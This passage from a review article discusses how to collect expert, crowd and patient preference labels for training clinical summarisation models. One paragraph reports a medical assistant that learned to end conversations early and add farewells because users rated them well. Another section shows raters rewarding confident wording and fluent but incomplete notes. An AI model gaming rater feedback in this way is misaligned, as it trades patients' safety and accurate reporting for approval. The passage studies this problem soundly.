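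### Routing hard cases to experts

Yang and colleagues also tested a compromise called *routing*, in which experts label the hard cases and crowd workers label the rest. To estimate difficulty without asking experts first, they trained an extraction model on nine tenths of the crowd's data and had it mark the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had marked every sentence. A sentence counted as hard if the workers' marks agreed poorly with the model's. They trained another model to predict this difficulty from the text alone, and experts relabelled the 1,000 abstracts with the largest number of hard sentences.

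Expert labels on these abstracts, combined with crowd labels on the others, raised the F1 from 65.3 to 70.3. Expert labels on 1,000 random abstracts raised it only to 68.3. Expert labels on both sets, about 1,750 distinct abstracts, raised it to 70.6, so adding expert labels on the random abstracts improved the score by only 0.3 points.

Calling in an expert whenever crowd workers disagree would be simpler but unreliable, because agreement among the workers was only weakly related to difficulty (a correlation of about 0.3). The same is likely to be true of omissions, since five lay readers who don't know that the kidney test matters will all agree that nothing is missing.

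*Med-EASi* (Basu, Vasu and colleagues, 2023) combined both rules to build training data for models that simplify medical texts. The team sent the more complex texts straight to five experts. Three crowd workers labelled each easier text, and an expert took over if their answers did not agree clearly enough. Crowd workers had to pass three rounds of screening, with pass rates of 83%, 80% and 15%, so only about one in ten qualified. The team trained its models only on the mixed labels, not on expert or crowd labels alone, so the results do not show how much the routing helped.

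### Lay ratings and confident wording

Studies of medical question answering have also used lay raters. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Med-PaLM, a Google model for medical questions. Lay raters found 80.3% of its answers helpful, compared with 60.6% for an earlier model, Flan-PaLM, and 91.1% for answers by clinicians. Clinicians rated the answers for bias and found slightly less of it in Med-PaLM's answers (0.8%) than in those by other clinicians (1.4%). The two groups of raters were asked different questions, so their ratings can't show whether lay people would have caught the errors that clinicians caught.

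For the next version of the model, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) drew three raters per answer from a pool of physicians and three from a pool of lay people. The lay pool was six people in India, which is very few to represent patients in general. Both works used the ratings to evaluate answers, not to train a model, and neither concerned summaries.

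*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes training a model on feedback from lay users of a medical assistant. The team wanted this feedback because experts' feedback is slow and fails to capture what different users need. Training directly on the users' ratings made the model end conversations early and write farewells such as "Bye!" up to four times as often, apparently because farewells attracted positive feedback. The team then converted the ratings into preference pairs and balanced the length of the answers. A summariser could similarly learn to overuse any feature that raters happen to like.

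Confident wording is one such feature. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowd workers marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers marked errors themselves in 300 texts per error type to estimate the true error rates.

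The crowd workers underreported factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source, especially in assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the unsure texts than in texts written without special instructions, probably because the unsure texts were shorter, but the crowd workers thought the unsure texts contained more. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68).

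Hosking and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, use medical texts or include physicians among their raters, so it remains possible that clinicians are just as easily swayed. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which makes their error counts an imperfect standard for comparison. Still, the risk for clinical summaries is serious because doctors often hedge for good reason. If a record says "probable pneumonia" and crowd workers prefer the summary that drops "probable", training on their preferences will push the model to present uncertain diagnoses as certain.

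### Disagreement among physicians

Physicians' labels are not necessarily reliable. The largest collection of their judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models respond in health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Physicians also judged whether models' responses met 34 shared criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The study did not train a language model, and the responses were answers to questions, not summaries.

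The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged a criterion met 77% of the time, and two raters answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, though by less than one might hope.

A few unusual raters can't explain the disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual raters lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty did not agree noticeably more, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had judged.

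Some of the variation may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice, and for one borderline diagnosis they agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. HealthBench can't show how common this is among its raters because no physician judged the same case twice.

It is also hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas built a model from simple features, such as response length, that ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the full text did no better than guessing. This makes it hard to send only the contentious cases to a panel. The results don't contradict Yang and colleagues, who predicted where lay workers would have trouble rather than where experts would differ.

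Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Even this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but developers can address it by giving raters the complete source and telling them who will read the summary. That is probably a better use of money than hiring more specialists.

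Experts can also agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), experts compared summaries of medical research. One way of organising the sources lowered a small model's summary ratings by 0.61 points for coverage and 0.56 for factuality but did not change which summaries the experts preferred. The study did not train a model on these preferences.

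Raters' specialty and workplace also bias their ratings. Three of the five clinicians who rated hospital courses for Aali and colleagues were radiologists, who may look for different things in a hospital course than the GP who takes over the patient's care. Doctors at the same hospital tend to share habits, such as how they order headings and which abbreviations they prefer. If they are the only raters, a model will learn these habits as if they were signs of quality, and high agreement among the raters will hide the problem.

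### Trainees, specialists and patients

Medical trainees cost less than senior doctors and are easier to recruit. In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 trainees answered exam-style questions about patients and marked how relevant each sentence of the case was. This is close to deciding what belongs in a summary, although the study was about answering questions and did not train a model on the labels. Only 2,918 of the 6,224 responses (47%) were correct, and the team discarded the relevance labels from the others. Most of the language models tested answered more questions correctly when they were given only the sentences that trainees had marked as highly relevant.

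Trainees can therefore pick out the important facts in a case they have understood, but they often don't understand hard cases. Developers could borrow the team's filter by asking each trainee, before they rate a summary, what the next doctor needs to do, and counting the rating only if the answer is right.

Specialists make sense as raters when the plan depends on knowledge that a general doctor may lack. HealthBench provides no evidence for matching every case to a specialty, but raters should at least be able to skip a case. An "I can't judge this" button would have kept many of the gastroenterologist's "comparable" answers in *Think Like a Doctor* out of the data.

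Patients are the right judges of whether they can understand summaries written for them. Basu and colleagues make the same point but did not test it. Crowd workers are a poor substitute. Basu and colleagues accepted only workers who were fluent in English and had some experience with medical information, which is sensible for labelling but excludes the people most likely to struggle with a discharge letter. Asking patients what they will do next, instead of whether the text was clear, also helps because people can misread a sentence without noticing.

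Patients can even catch some mistakes that a clinician would miss. The woman with pneumonia knows she had no cough. But she could find the summary clear and not know that it should have mentioned a blood test, so a clinician still has to check the content.

### A budget example

Suppose a developer has $24,000 to spend on preference pairs of discharge summaries. All the prices and rates below are invented.

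- A physician needs 20 minutes per pair at $120 an hour, which comes to $40.
- Five crowd workers get $2 each and the majority decides, which comes to $10 per pair.
- A quarter of the pairs are hard, because one note reads better and the other contains an important fact.
- Physicians and crowd workers both choose correctly on 90% of the easy pairs. On hard pairs, physicians are right 80% of the time and the crowd only 40%, since most workers go for the smoother note.
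- With routing, software sends a third of all pairs to physicians and manages to include 80% of the hard ones. The software is free.

| Plan | Pairs labelled | Correct labels | Hard pairs right | Hard pairs wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physicians | 600 | 525 (87.5%) | 120 | 30 |
| All crowd | 2,400 | 1,860 (77.5%) | 240 | 360 |
| Routed | 1,200 | 1,026 (85.5%) | 216 | 84 |

Crowd workers deliver by far the most correct labels, but most of their labels on the hard pairs are wrong. A developer who chose them for the number of correct labels would therefore train the model to leave out important facts when the note reads better without them, and buying more crowd labels would only reinforce this.

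As a crude comparison, subtracting the wrong labels from the right ones on hard pairs gives +90 for physicians, −120 for the crowd and +132 for routing. Routing's advantage depends on how well the software finds the hard pairs. If the software chose at random, it would find only a third of them and routing's score would drop to +20. It has to find about 63% to match the all-physician plan.

The crowd's accuracy on hard pairs matters just as much. If it were 60% instead of 40%, the all-crowd plan would have a balance of +120 and beat the all-physician plan. A developer can measure this accuracy cheaply before spending the rest of the budget. A clinician takes 100 good notes, deletes one important fact from a copy of each, and edits the copy to hide the gap. The developer then knows which note in each pair is better, and the crowd's labels for all 100 pairs cost $1,000.

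## What clinicians' ratings reward and penalise

The budget example assumed that physicians choose correctly on most hard pairs. Whether real clinicians do so depends on which features of a summary sway them. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, which tested whether a model was good enough to use by having clinicians rate summaries by models and by people, usually without knowing who wrote which. Unlike Wang and colleagues, these researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so their results show what these clinicians' preference labels would reward, but not how a model trained on those labels would write.

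Many of these studies also had clinicians rate one quality at a time. When a physician marks one summary as more complete, that shows which summary has more of the important facts, but not how much the physician values completeness. Overall choices, overall scores and written comments are better evidence of what clinicians reward, but fewer studies collected them.

### Coverage

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had ten physicians compare GPT-4's summaries with those written by medical experts. Five radiologists judged radiology impressions, and five hospital doctors judged shortened patient questions and medical problem lists based on progress notes. Each physician read the same 100 cases per task and marked on a five-point scale which summary was more complete, which contained less false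 information and which contained less unimportant information. Across all three questions, the physicians favoured the model's summary in 36% of responses and the expert's in 19%, and saw no meaningful difference in 45%.

Completeness was the only quality on which clinicians rated GPT-4 above the experts in all three tasks. Length can't explain this, because the texts were about equally long. The problem lists, for example, averaged 29 tokens for the model and 27 for the experts. In one case, GPT-4 listed low blood pressure and anaemia, which the expert had missed, but left out the patient's history of high blood pressure.

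A later study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), also found the model's summaries more complete. It compared physicians' summaries of 100 hospital stays in New York with summaries of the same stays drafted by a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Junior doctors had three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions on a scale from −10 (the physician's is much better) to +10 (the model's is much better), and completeness averaged +3.00. Length may have contributed, because the edited model summaries averaged 237 words and the edited physician summaries 207.

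*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that the model's summaries at a Dutch hospital were less complete but more concise than the physicians'.

Physicians' comments show more directly that they care about coverage, and they also show which facts physicians want included. Emergency physicians often open a note with a "one-liner", a single sentence on the patient's history and reason for coming. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had 21 emergency physicians compare the original one-liners from 99 visits with ones by GPT-4o. One rater preferred the doctor's sentence because it mentioned that a patient with abdominal pain had previously had drug-resistant bacteria in their urine. Another preferred the model's because the doctor's left out a history of arrhythmia,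 which could have caused the patient's dizziness before a fall.

Both facts matter because of the complaint that brought the patient in. A model trained on too few such choices might fail to learn that link and learn only to list more old diagnoses.

### Correctness

Ratings of GPT-4o's and the physicians' one-liners differed most on accuracy, averaging 4.18 and 3.40 out of 5 respectively. Several comments show that unsupported statements influenced the raters. One rater chose the model's sentence because it contained no invented medical history, adding that "accuracy matters even if incomplete". Another rejected a sentence that wrongly described the patient as being on oxygen.

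But some of the physicians' "errors" may have been true. The physician who wrote the original sentence had examined and talked to the patient, while the raters and the model had only the complaint, the patient's age and sex, and notes from an earlier hospital stay. Anything the physician had learned at the bedside could therefore look unsupported. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 of 111 ratings because the two sentences dealt with different complaints, and they regard the remaining gap as a likely upper limit on the model's real advantage. The raters' limited information makes the comparison unfair to the physicians, but it would do less harm in training, because a model that has only the notes should stick to them.

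Van Veen and colleagues also found invented information in 5% of GPT-4's summaries and 12% of the experts', and misreadings of ambiguous text in 6% and 9%. The physicians rated the model's texts as more correct on two of the three tasks. One physician noticed an unsupported diagnosis of urinary tract infection in a problem list and assumed the model had invented it. The expert had, but the physician still marked down the text that contained the error. If the error were less obvious, the same suspicion could lead a rater to mark down whichever text sounds like a model wrote it.

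In the hospital-course study, the physicians' texts did slightly better at avoiding invented or wrong statements, by 0.98 points on the 20-point range. The senior doctors saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons. They rated the physician's version better in 52, but only slightly better in 43 of those. With differences this small, a choice between two texts could easily depend on something other than accuracy.

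Clinicians also distinguish between errors by the harm they could do. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 2 7B, to write the note that goes with a patient from the emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians each scored notes written by the model and by physicians for 50 patients. They flagged invented information in only five of the 150 ratings of the model's notes and thought it posed little or no risk. Faulty logic worried them more, and in 11 ratings they gave it a 2 on a safety scale where 1 means a life-threatening risk.

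For the woman with pneumonia, a made-up detail about her journey to hospital would be unsupported but harmless. "Her kidney function is worse, so restart ramipril" combines a true fact with a bad conclusion. Clinicians who are asked to rate only unsupported statements would penalise the first error and might miss the second, so they should also be asked whether the conclusions follow from the facts.

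### Length and superfluous detail

GPs found superfluous content far more often in GPT-4's summaries than in their colleagues'. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, seven GPs wrote 70 fictional patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and a GP who had not written it each produced a summary, with the same instruction to write about 100 words. Three other GPs from the group then rated each pair of summaries. The rater agreed that nothing was superfluous in 91.9% of ratings of the GPs' summaries, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's.

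The GPs' summaries also got the higher overall mark, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, even though GPT-4's were less likely to leave out important information. A model trained on the overall marks would probably learn to cut more, possibly including important information. However, the raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time. They may have marked their colleagues' work more kindly, so it is hard to tell how much the padding itself lowered GPT-4's marks.

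Longer summaries did better in a small comparison that included no human-written ones. In *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared models' summaries of 18 hospital admission notes. The full notes in the collection averaged 412 words, the longest kind of summary 262 and the shortest 87. The clinicians preferred the longest kind to the shortest in 9 of 12 comparisons for relevance and 9 of 12 for how well it supported decisions. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Different models wrote the two kinds of summary, so they differed in more than length.

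Boll and colleagues also checked whether the extra words were useful by training three language models to tell from a text whether the patient had heart failure. They measured how often each model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it. The average was 94% with the full notes, 93% with the longest summaries and 90% with the shortest. This fits the clinicians' preference, but one of the three models accounted for most of the drop. The results also show that a summary can lose nearly four fifths of the words and keep most of the information relevant to one diagnosis. However, a summary could omit other facts, such as a planned blood test, without affecting this score.

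An explicit length limit seems to help make summaries concise. Van Veen and colleagues told GPT-4 to summarise patients' questions in 15 words or fewer and to list three to seven problems for progress notes. On both tasks, the physicians found GPT-4's summaries more concise than the experts'. They did not for radiology reports, where the prompt asked only for "minimal text". The tasks differ in other ways, but a limit is easy enough to try before collecting any labels.

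Raters don't seem to mind a modest difference in length. Small and colleagues found no significant difference in conciseness between the edited hospital courses, although the model-based versions were 30 words longer. The junior doctors had already shortened both kinds of text. On average they deleted similar amounts, 396 characters from each of the model's drafts and 422 from each physician's text, but they added only 197 characters to the model's drafts, compared with 359 to the physicians' texts.

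These results suggest that clinicians dislike extra words unless those words add relevant facts. A reward model could still learn the simpler rule that longer is better, as the one by Stiennon and colleagues partly did. Pairs in which the shorter summary is better would help prevent that.

### Order, timing and structure

Raters in the emergency study cared about when things happened. One praised a sentence because it "actually gets the date right", and another because it made clear that many of the problems came from a recent hospital stay. In early tests, GPT-4o presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. The team then added similar cases with physicians' one-liners to its prompt, which greatly reduced these errors but did not remove them.

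The senior doctors in the hospital-course study likewise blamed many of the model's wrong statements on awkward language and a muddled order of events. The tool had to summarise each note, then each day, then the changes between days, because the whole record did not fit into GPT-4's input. The researchers attribute many errors of chronology to these repeated summaries. Newer models can read much longer records at once, so this fault should become rarer. Where it remains, it is a fault of correctness, because a sentence such as "the team stopped ramipril and her kidney function got worse" uses only true facts but suggests the wrong cause.

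There is less evidence about layout. *DistillNote* compared three kinds of summary, one of which had separate sections for the complaint, the medical history, the examination, and the family and social background. The clinicians called these summaries "organized" but preferred the longest kind in 8 of 12 comparisons for relevance and 7 of 12 for supporting decisions, which is compatible with no preference.

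In the handoff study, the physicians' notes and the model's differed most on readability, scoring 4.64 and 4.00 out of 5 respectively. The three raters also agreed least on readability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for completeness. A developer who trains on readability scores will therefore need more raters per note, or the model may learn one doctor's preferences.

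### Neutral and plain wording

Models often write in a more neutral tone than doctors do, but it is unclear whether this makes raters prefer their summaries. Golchini and colleagues describe GPT-4o's one-liners as often more neutrally phrased, but neutral wording was not among the four themes they identified in the raters' reasons: factual reliability, relevant context, timing and information that helps with decisions.

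The GPs found the language suitable for sharing with a patient in 68.6% of ratings of GPT-4's summaries and 53.3% of ratings of their colleagues'. They also more often agreed that they understood GPT-4's summaries. In the handoff study, raters found the physicians' notes more readable, even though these used more jargon and shortcuts. The results may differ because the handoff notes were meant for other doctors. An emergency physician and a ward doctor both understand "SOB" as shortness of breath, but a patient reading their record may mistake it for an insult.

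The physicians in the study by Van Veen and colleagues didn't consistently like or dislike literal summaries either. One patient's question mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy". GPT-4 kept the phrase, while the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which means that the diabetes caused the nerve damage. For training, it would be better to write a rule about tone into the instructions than to hope that a model learns one from the physicians' choices.

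### Clinical judgement and synthesis

The expert's reading of "diabetic neuropathy" is good clinical judgement only if it is correct; otherwise it is an unsupported statement. Raters reward correct inferences when they recognise them. Some emergency physicians preferred a colleague's one-liner because it helped them decide what to do next. One one-liner mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have made the rater see the patient sooner, and another made it clear which specialists to call.

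The most detailed comments on judgement come from a study of medical literature, not patient records. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a clinical question. Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions from research abstracts. Each specialist then assessed all four answers to each of five questions other than their own. They preferred the expert's answer in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice the rate expected by chance.

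In their comments, specialists praised answers that followed a clinician's reasoning, gave useful doses, mentioned contraindications and identified where the evidence was still too limited for a conclusion. They disliked answers that only listed findings. One specialist wrote that the writer of one answer seemed to be "trying to help readers interpret the data as a clinician".

In many of these comments, the specialists were answering a different question, about why they thought a person had written the text. They guessed correctly in 64% of evaluations, and raters may prefer a text because they recognise it as a colleague's. But they did not always prefer the answer they thought was human. One specialist correctly identified the expert's text but still thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

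### Why the studies disagree about who writes better

The overall results differ a good deal, as the table shows.

| Study | Text | Model | Human text | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Veen and colleagues | Impressions, questions, problem lists | GPT-4 | From routine care, or by a panel of experts | Model ahead |
| Aali and colleagues | Hospital courses | GPT-4, Llama 2 13B | From routine care | GPT-4 ahead, Llama 2 level with clinicians |
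| Golchini and colleagues | Emergency one-liners | GPT-4o | From routine care | Model chosen 50 times, physician 38, tie 11 |
| Small and colleagues | Edited hospital courses | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | From routine care, then edited | No significant difference |
| Hartman and colleagues | Handoff notes | Llama 2 7B | From routine care, on a set template | Physicians ahead |
| *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* | Overviews of GP records | GPT-4 | Written for the study | GPs slightly ahead |
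| Lozano and colleagues | Literature summaries | Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Written for the study | Experts ahead |

The quality of the human text probably explains much of this. Clinicians did best when they wrote specifically for the study. The GPs spent a median of seven minutes reading each record before summarising it, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment. The headache specialists knew that colleagues would judge their answers. Notes from routine care are usually worse because doctors write them between interruptions. If a developer pairs a model's summary with a hurried note, the label "model better" may mostly reflect how bad the note was. Choosing between two drafts by the same model is harder, and the resulting label is more informative.

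Ratings also depend on the model. In the study by Aali and colleagues, GPT-4 outscored the clinicians' originals on comprehensiveness, conciseness, correctness and fluency, while the fine-tuned Llama 2 did not differ significantly from them. The handoff study used an even smaller version of Llama 2 because the hospital's data had to stay on its own limited hardware. All of these models are now outdated, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare with clinicians, but the raters' reasons are likely to stay relevant for longer.

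Most of GPT-4's best results also come from short sources, in which there is less to overlook. Aali and colleagues gave their clinicians sources of at most 1,024 tokens. Van Veen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on doctor-patient conversations but left them out of the reader study because the transcripts would have been too long for the physicians to read. Developers collecting labels for summaries of long records can't assume that clinicians would favour the same things, especially if the clinicians don't have time to read the whole source.

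Clinicians' summaries can also score lower because of the source raters check them against. Aali and colleagues used the discharge summary with the hospital course removed. The doctor who wrote the original hospital course knew the whole stay, so the text may contain true events that appear nowhere else in the summary. Raters would have had to treat these as errors, as in the emergency study. In the handoff study, raters reviewed the records of the emergency visit itself and gave the physicians' notes 4.90 out of 5 for correctness.

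### When scores and choices diverge

The one-liners by GPT-4o scored 0.78 points higher for accuracy, 0.44 for completeness and 0.67 for usefulness, and all three differences are statistically significant. Yet the physicians preferred the model's sentence in only 50 of the 88 comparisons that weren't ties (56.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.4% to 66.7%). If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

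The averages can hide how the differences are spread. Suppose the model's sentence scores 3 points higher in five cases, because the doctor's contains a serious error, and 1 point lower in five others. The model leads by an average of 1 point, but each side wins five times. Choices don't record the size of a difference, which also makes them noisier than scores for the same number of cases. A rater who picks a favourite can also consider things that none of the three scales measures, such as a hint about which specialist to call.

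Different raters also use the scale differently. This matters less here because the same physician scored both sentences in each case, so a strict rater marked down both. But with only one rater per case, nobody can tell whether a second physician would have made the same choice.

The headache study shows the opposite pattern. Raters clearly preferred the experts' answers to Sonnet's, even though the two had almost identical scores for correctness (9.14 and 9.12 out of 10), identical scores for conciseness (9.52), and no significant difference in completeness or usefulness. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, the raters started from 10 and took off a point for every flaw, such as a wrong dose, so a helpful explanation could not raise these scores. The PDSQI-9, by contrast, includes an item for synthesis.

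Adding scores together causes another problem, because the total treats a point of completeness as worth exactly as much as a point of correctness. In the hospital-course study, the differences were +3.00 for completeness, −1.02 for conciseness, +0.70 for cohesion and −0.98 for freedom from invented or wrong statements. They add up to +1.70 on a scale from −40 to +40, which was not significant. A developer who trains on scores has to choose the weights openly, whereas when raters choose between summaries, each applies their own weights without anyone seeing them.

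If a clinician prefers the summary with the lower correctness score, a second clinician should review the pair before it is used for training. The table shows how training on clinicians' preferences would change a model's summaries and how well the evidence supports this.

| Feature | Direction of preference | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts relevant to the patient's current problem | In favour | Fairly strong, though GPs gave higher overall marks to summaries that omitted more |
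| Unsupported or wrong statements | Against | Strong for errors that raters notice; some sources made true statements look false |
| Superfluous detail | Against | Moderate; the clearest result comes from raters who usually recognised the author |
| Greater length as such | Unclear | Weak; the direct test had two raters and 12 comparisons |
| Correct dates and order of events | In favour | Moderate; it rests mainly on comments |
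| Separate sections | Unclear | Weak |
| Neutral or patient-friendly wording | Perhaps slightly in favour | Weak; no study tested its effect on choices |
| Clinical judgement and synthesis | In favour if the inference is right | Moderate; the most detailed comments concern literature, not patient records |

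## How a fluent but incomplete note can win

Clinicians tend to favour notes that contain the facts relevant to the patient's problem, but they can only mark a note down for an omission they notice. A rater can check an unsupported statement such as the dry cough, but has to read the source to find an omission. A note that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as a note on a patient who has no allergies. Raters in a hurry will probably cut back first on reading the source, since they can judge a note's style without it.

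Seeing a second, more thorough note helps the rater, but not if both notes leave out the same fact, as two drafts by the same model may well do. The rater's choice between them then can't teach the model to include that fact.

### When extra votes make the label worse

Suppose clinicians compare two notes on the same visit. One is clumsy but records that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The other is polished but leaves the allergy out. A rater who notices this picks the polished note only 5% of the time, and a rater who doesn't notice picks it 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If a share $q$ of raters notice, the polished note wins a single vote with probability

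$$p = 0.05q + 0.80(1-q) = 0.80 - 0.75q$$

This is more than one half when $q$ is below 0.4. The incomplete note therefore wins most votes if fewer than 40% of raters notice the omission, even though nearly everyone who notices it rejects the note.

If 30% notice, the polished note wins 57.5% of single votes. If a developer instead takes the majority vote of three raters, the polished note wins when at least two of them pick it, which happens with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, or about 61%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming raters vote independently.

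| Raters who notice | Incomplete note wins a single vote | Wins a majority of three | Wins a majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| 30% | 57.5% | 61% | 64% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% |

Majority votes cancel out raters' random mistakes. Here most raters make the same mistake, so extra votes make the wrong label more likely. In the earlier budget example, physicians were right on 80% of the hard pairs and crowd workers on 40%. With the probabilities used here, that would mean 80% of the physicians but only about 27% of the crowd workers noticed the missing fact.

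A reward model trained on many single votes of this kind would also learn the wrong ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a note that wins 57.5% of votes scores higher than the other note by $\log(0.575/0.425)$, or about 0.30. More votes would only estimate this wrong difference more precisely.

Combining the raters' findings works better than combining their votes. Suppose the three raters write down what each note is missing and read one another's lists before they vote. The chance that at least one has noticed the missing allergy is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. If reading about the omission has the same effect as noticing it, the polished note wins only 31% of the majorities instead of 61%. This takes longer than a simple vote but needs no additional raters.

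### How a total score hides the loss

A total score can hide that a summary is incomplete, even when raters notice. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a Dutch hospital, with one summary in each pair written by GPT-4o and the other by a physician. Two clinicians scored each pair without knowing who wrote which summary, giving up to 5 points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness.

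| | GPT-4o | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 124 words | 204 words |
| Median completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Median correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Median total | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Both raters would trust the summary | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The model lost as many points on completeness as it gained on conciseness, so the totals were tied. Training on such totals would not penalise the model for leaving out a fact if the shorter text gained back the lost point for conciseness. For the woman with pneumonia, leaving out the repeat kidney test would shorten the note by about ten words.

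At least one of the two raters would not have trusted 43 of GPT-4o's summaries (14.7%) for routine use, compared with 13 of the physicians' (4.5%). The totals did not show this difference. The paper points out that raters may have trusted the model's summaries less because they recognised its style. But some of the model's summaries had serious gaps. Twenty scored 2 or less for completeness, and these most often lacked the clinical course (10 summaries) or the management plan (9).

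The raters did not have the full patient record. They could spot an omission only if the other summary contained the fact or the text had an obvious gap, so they probably missed omissions in both kinds of summary. They also reported no invented facts, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they could not check the summaries against the record. The paper defends this set-up as realistic because a GP often has only the summary too. It is therefore a fair test of reader satisfaction, but a poor way to collect labels for training.

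### How often AI-drafted notes leave things out

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, often omit information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of such notes, in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in summaries of patient records. Clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations in the 147 chart summaries from the study of a working record system described earlier.

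These counts don't show how much the omissions matter, so in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, evaluators found deleted words or omissions with all six scribes they tested, yet they rated the medical notes of all six "good" or "excellent". Without harm grades, it is hard to tell whether the gaps were trivial or the evaluators gave them too little weight.

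*One note in three* (2026) measures failures in notes from three scribes already in commercial use. The team, which also built the benchmark by Fox and colleagues, ran the same 142 consultations through all three products and got 565 notes. The team's checks confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. The most common failures were missing or wrong allergy and medication information. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place.

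The 31.3% includes every kind of failure, not just omissions. It drops to 24.8% without invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied. But the census may undercount omissions. Its checks confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Many of the suspected omissions may have been unimportant, but omissions are also harder to confirm, because the checker has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note.

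### Whether physicians notice

There is less evidence than one might expect that people find omissions harder to spot than other errors, and one experiment suggests that they don't. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had primary care physicians review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* similarly reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

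The experiment was small. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. If that is two thirds of the group, about 20 physicians took part, and the experiment could have detected only a large difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians were editing replies to patients, which is a different task from checking two summaries against a long record.

If the result holds for clinical notes, physicians are not especially prone to missing omissions. The incomplete note is still just as likely to win, because the vote example only requires that fewer than 40% of raters notice the omission. If a quarter to a third of raters noticed, it would win 55% to 61% of single votes. A note with an unsupported statement could win in the same way if raters missed the error as often. This suggests that the problem is partly how carefully people review drafts in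 general, and raters who are paid to compare two notes with the source may well do better.

Nobody seems to have measured this properly for clinical notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes mostly measure time and workload, not whether physicians catch errors in the drafts. Developers can measure it for their own raters with the test suggested for the budget example, in which a clinician deletes one important fact from a copy of each note.

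Making these copies is hard because notes often repeat facts. A clinician who deletes "allergic to penicillin" from the history also has to look for "doxycycline because of her allergy" in the plan. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

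### LLM judges and missing facts

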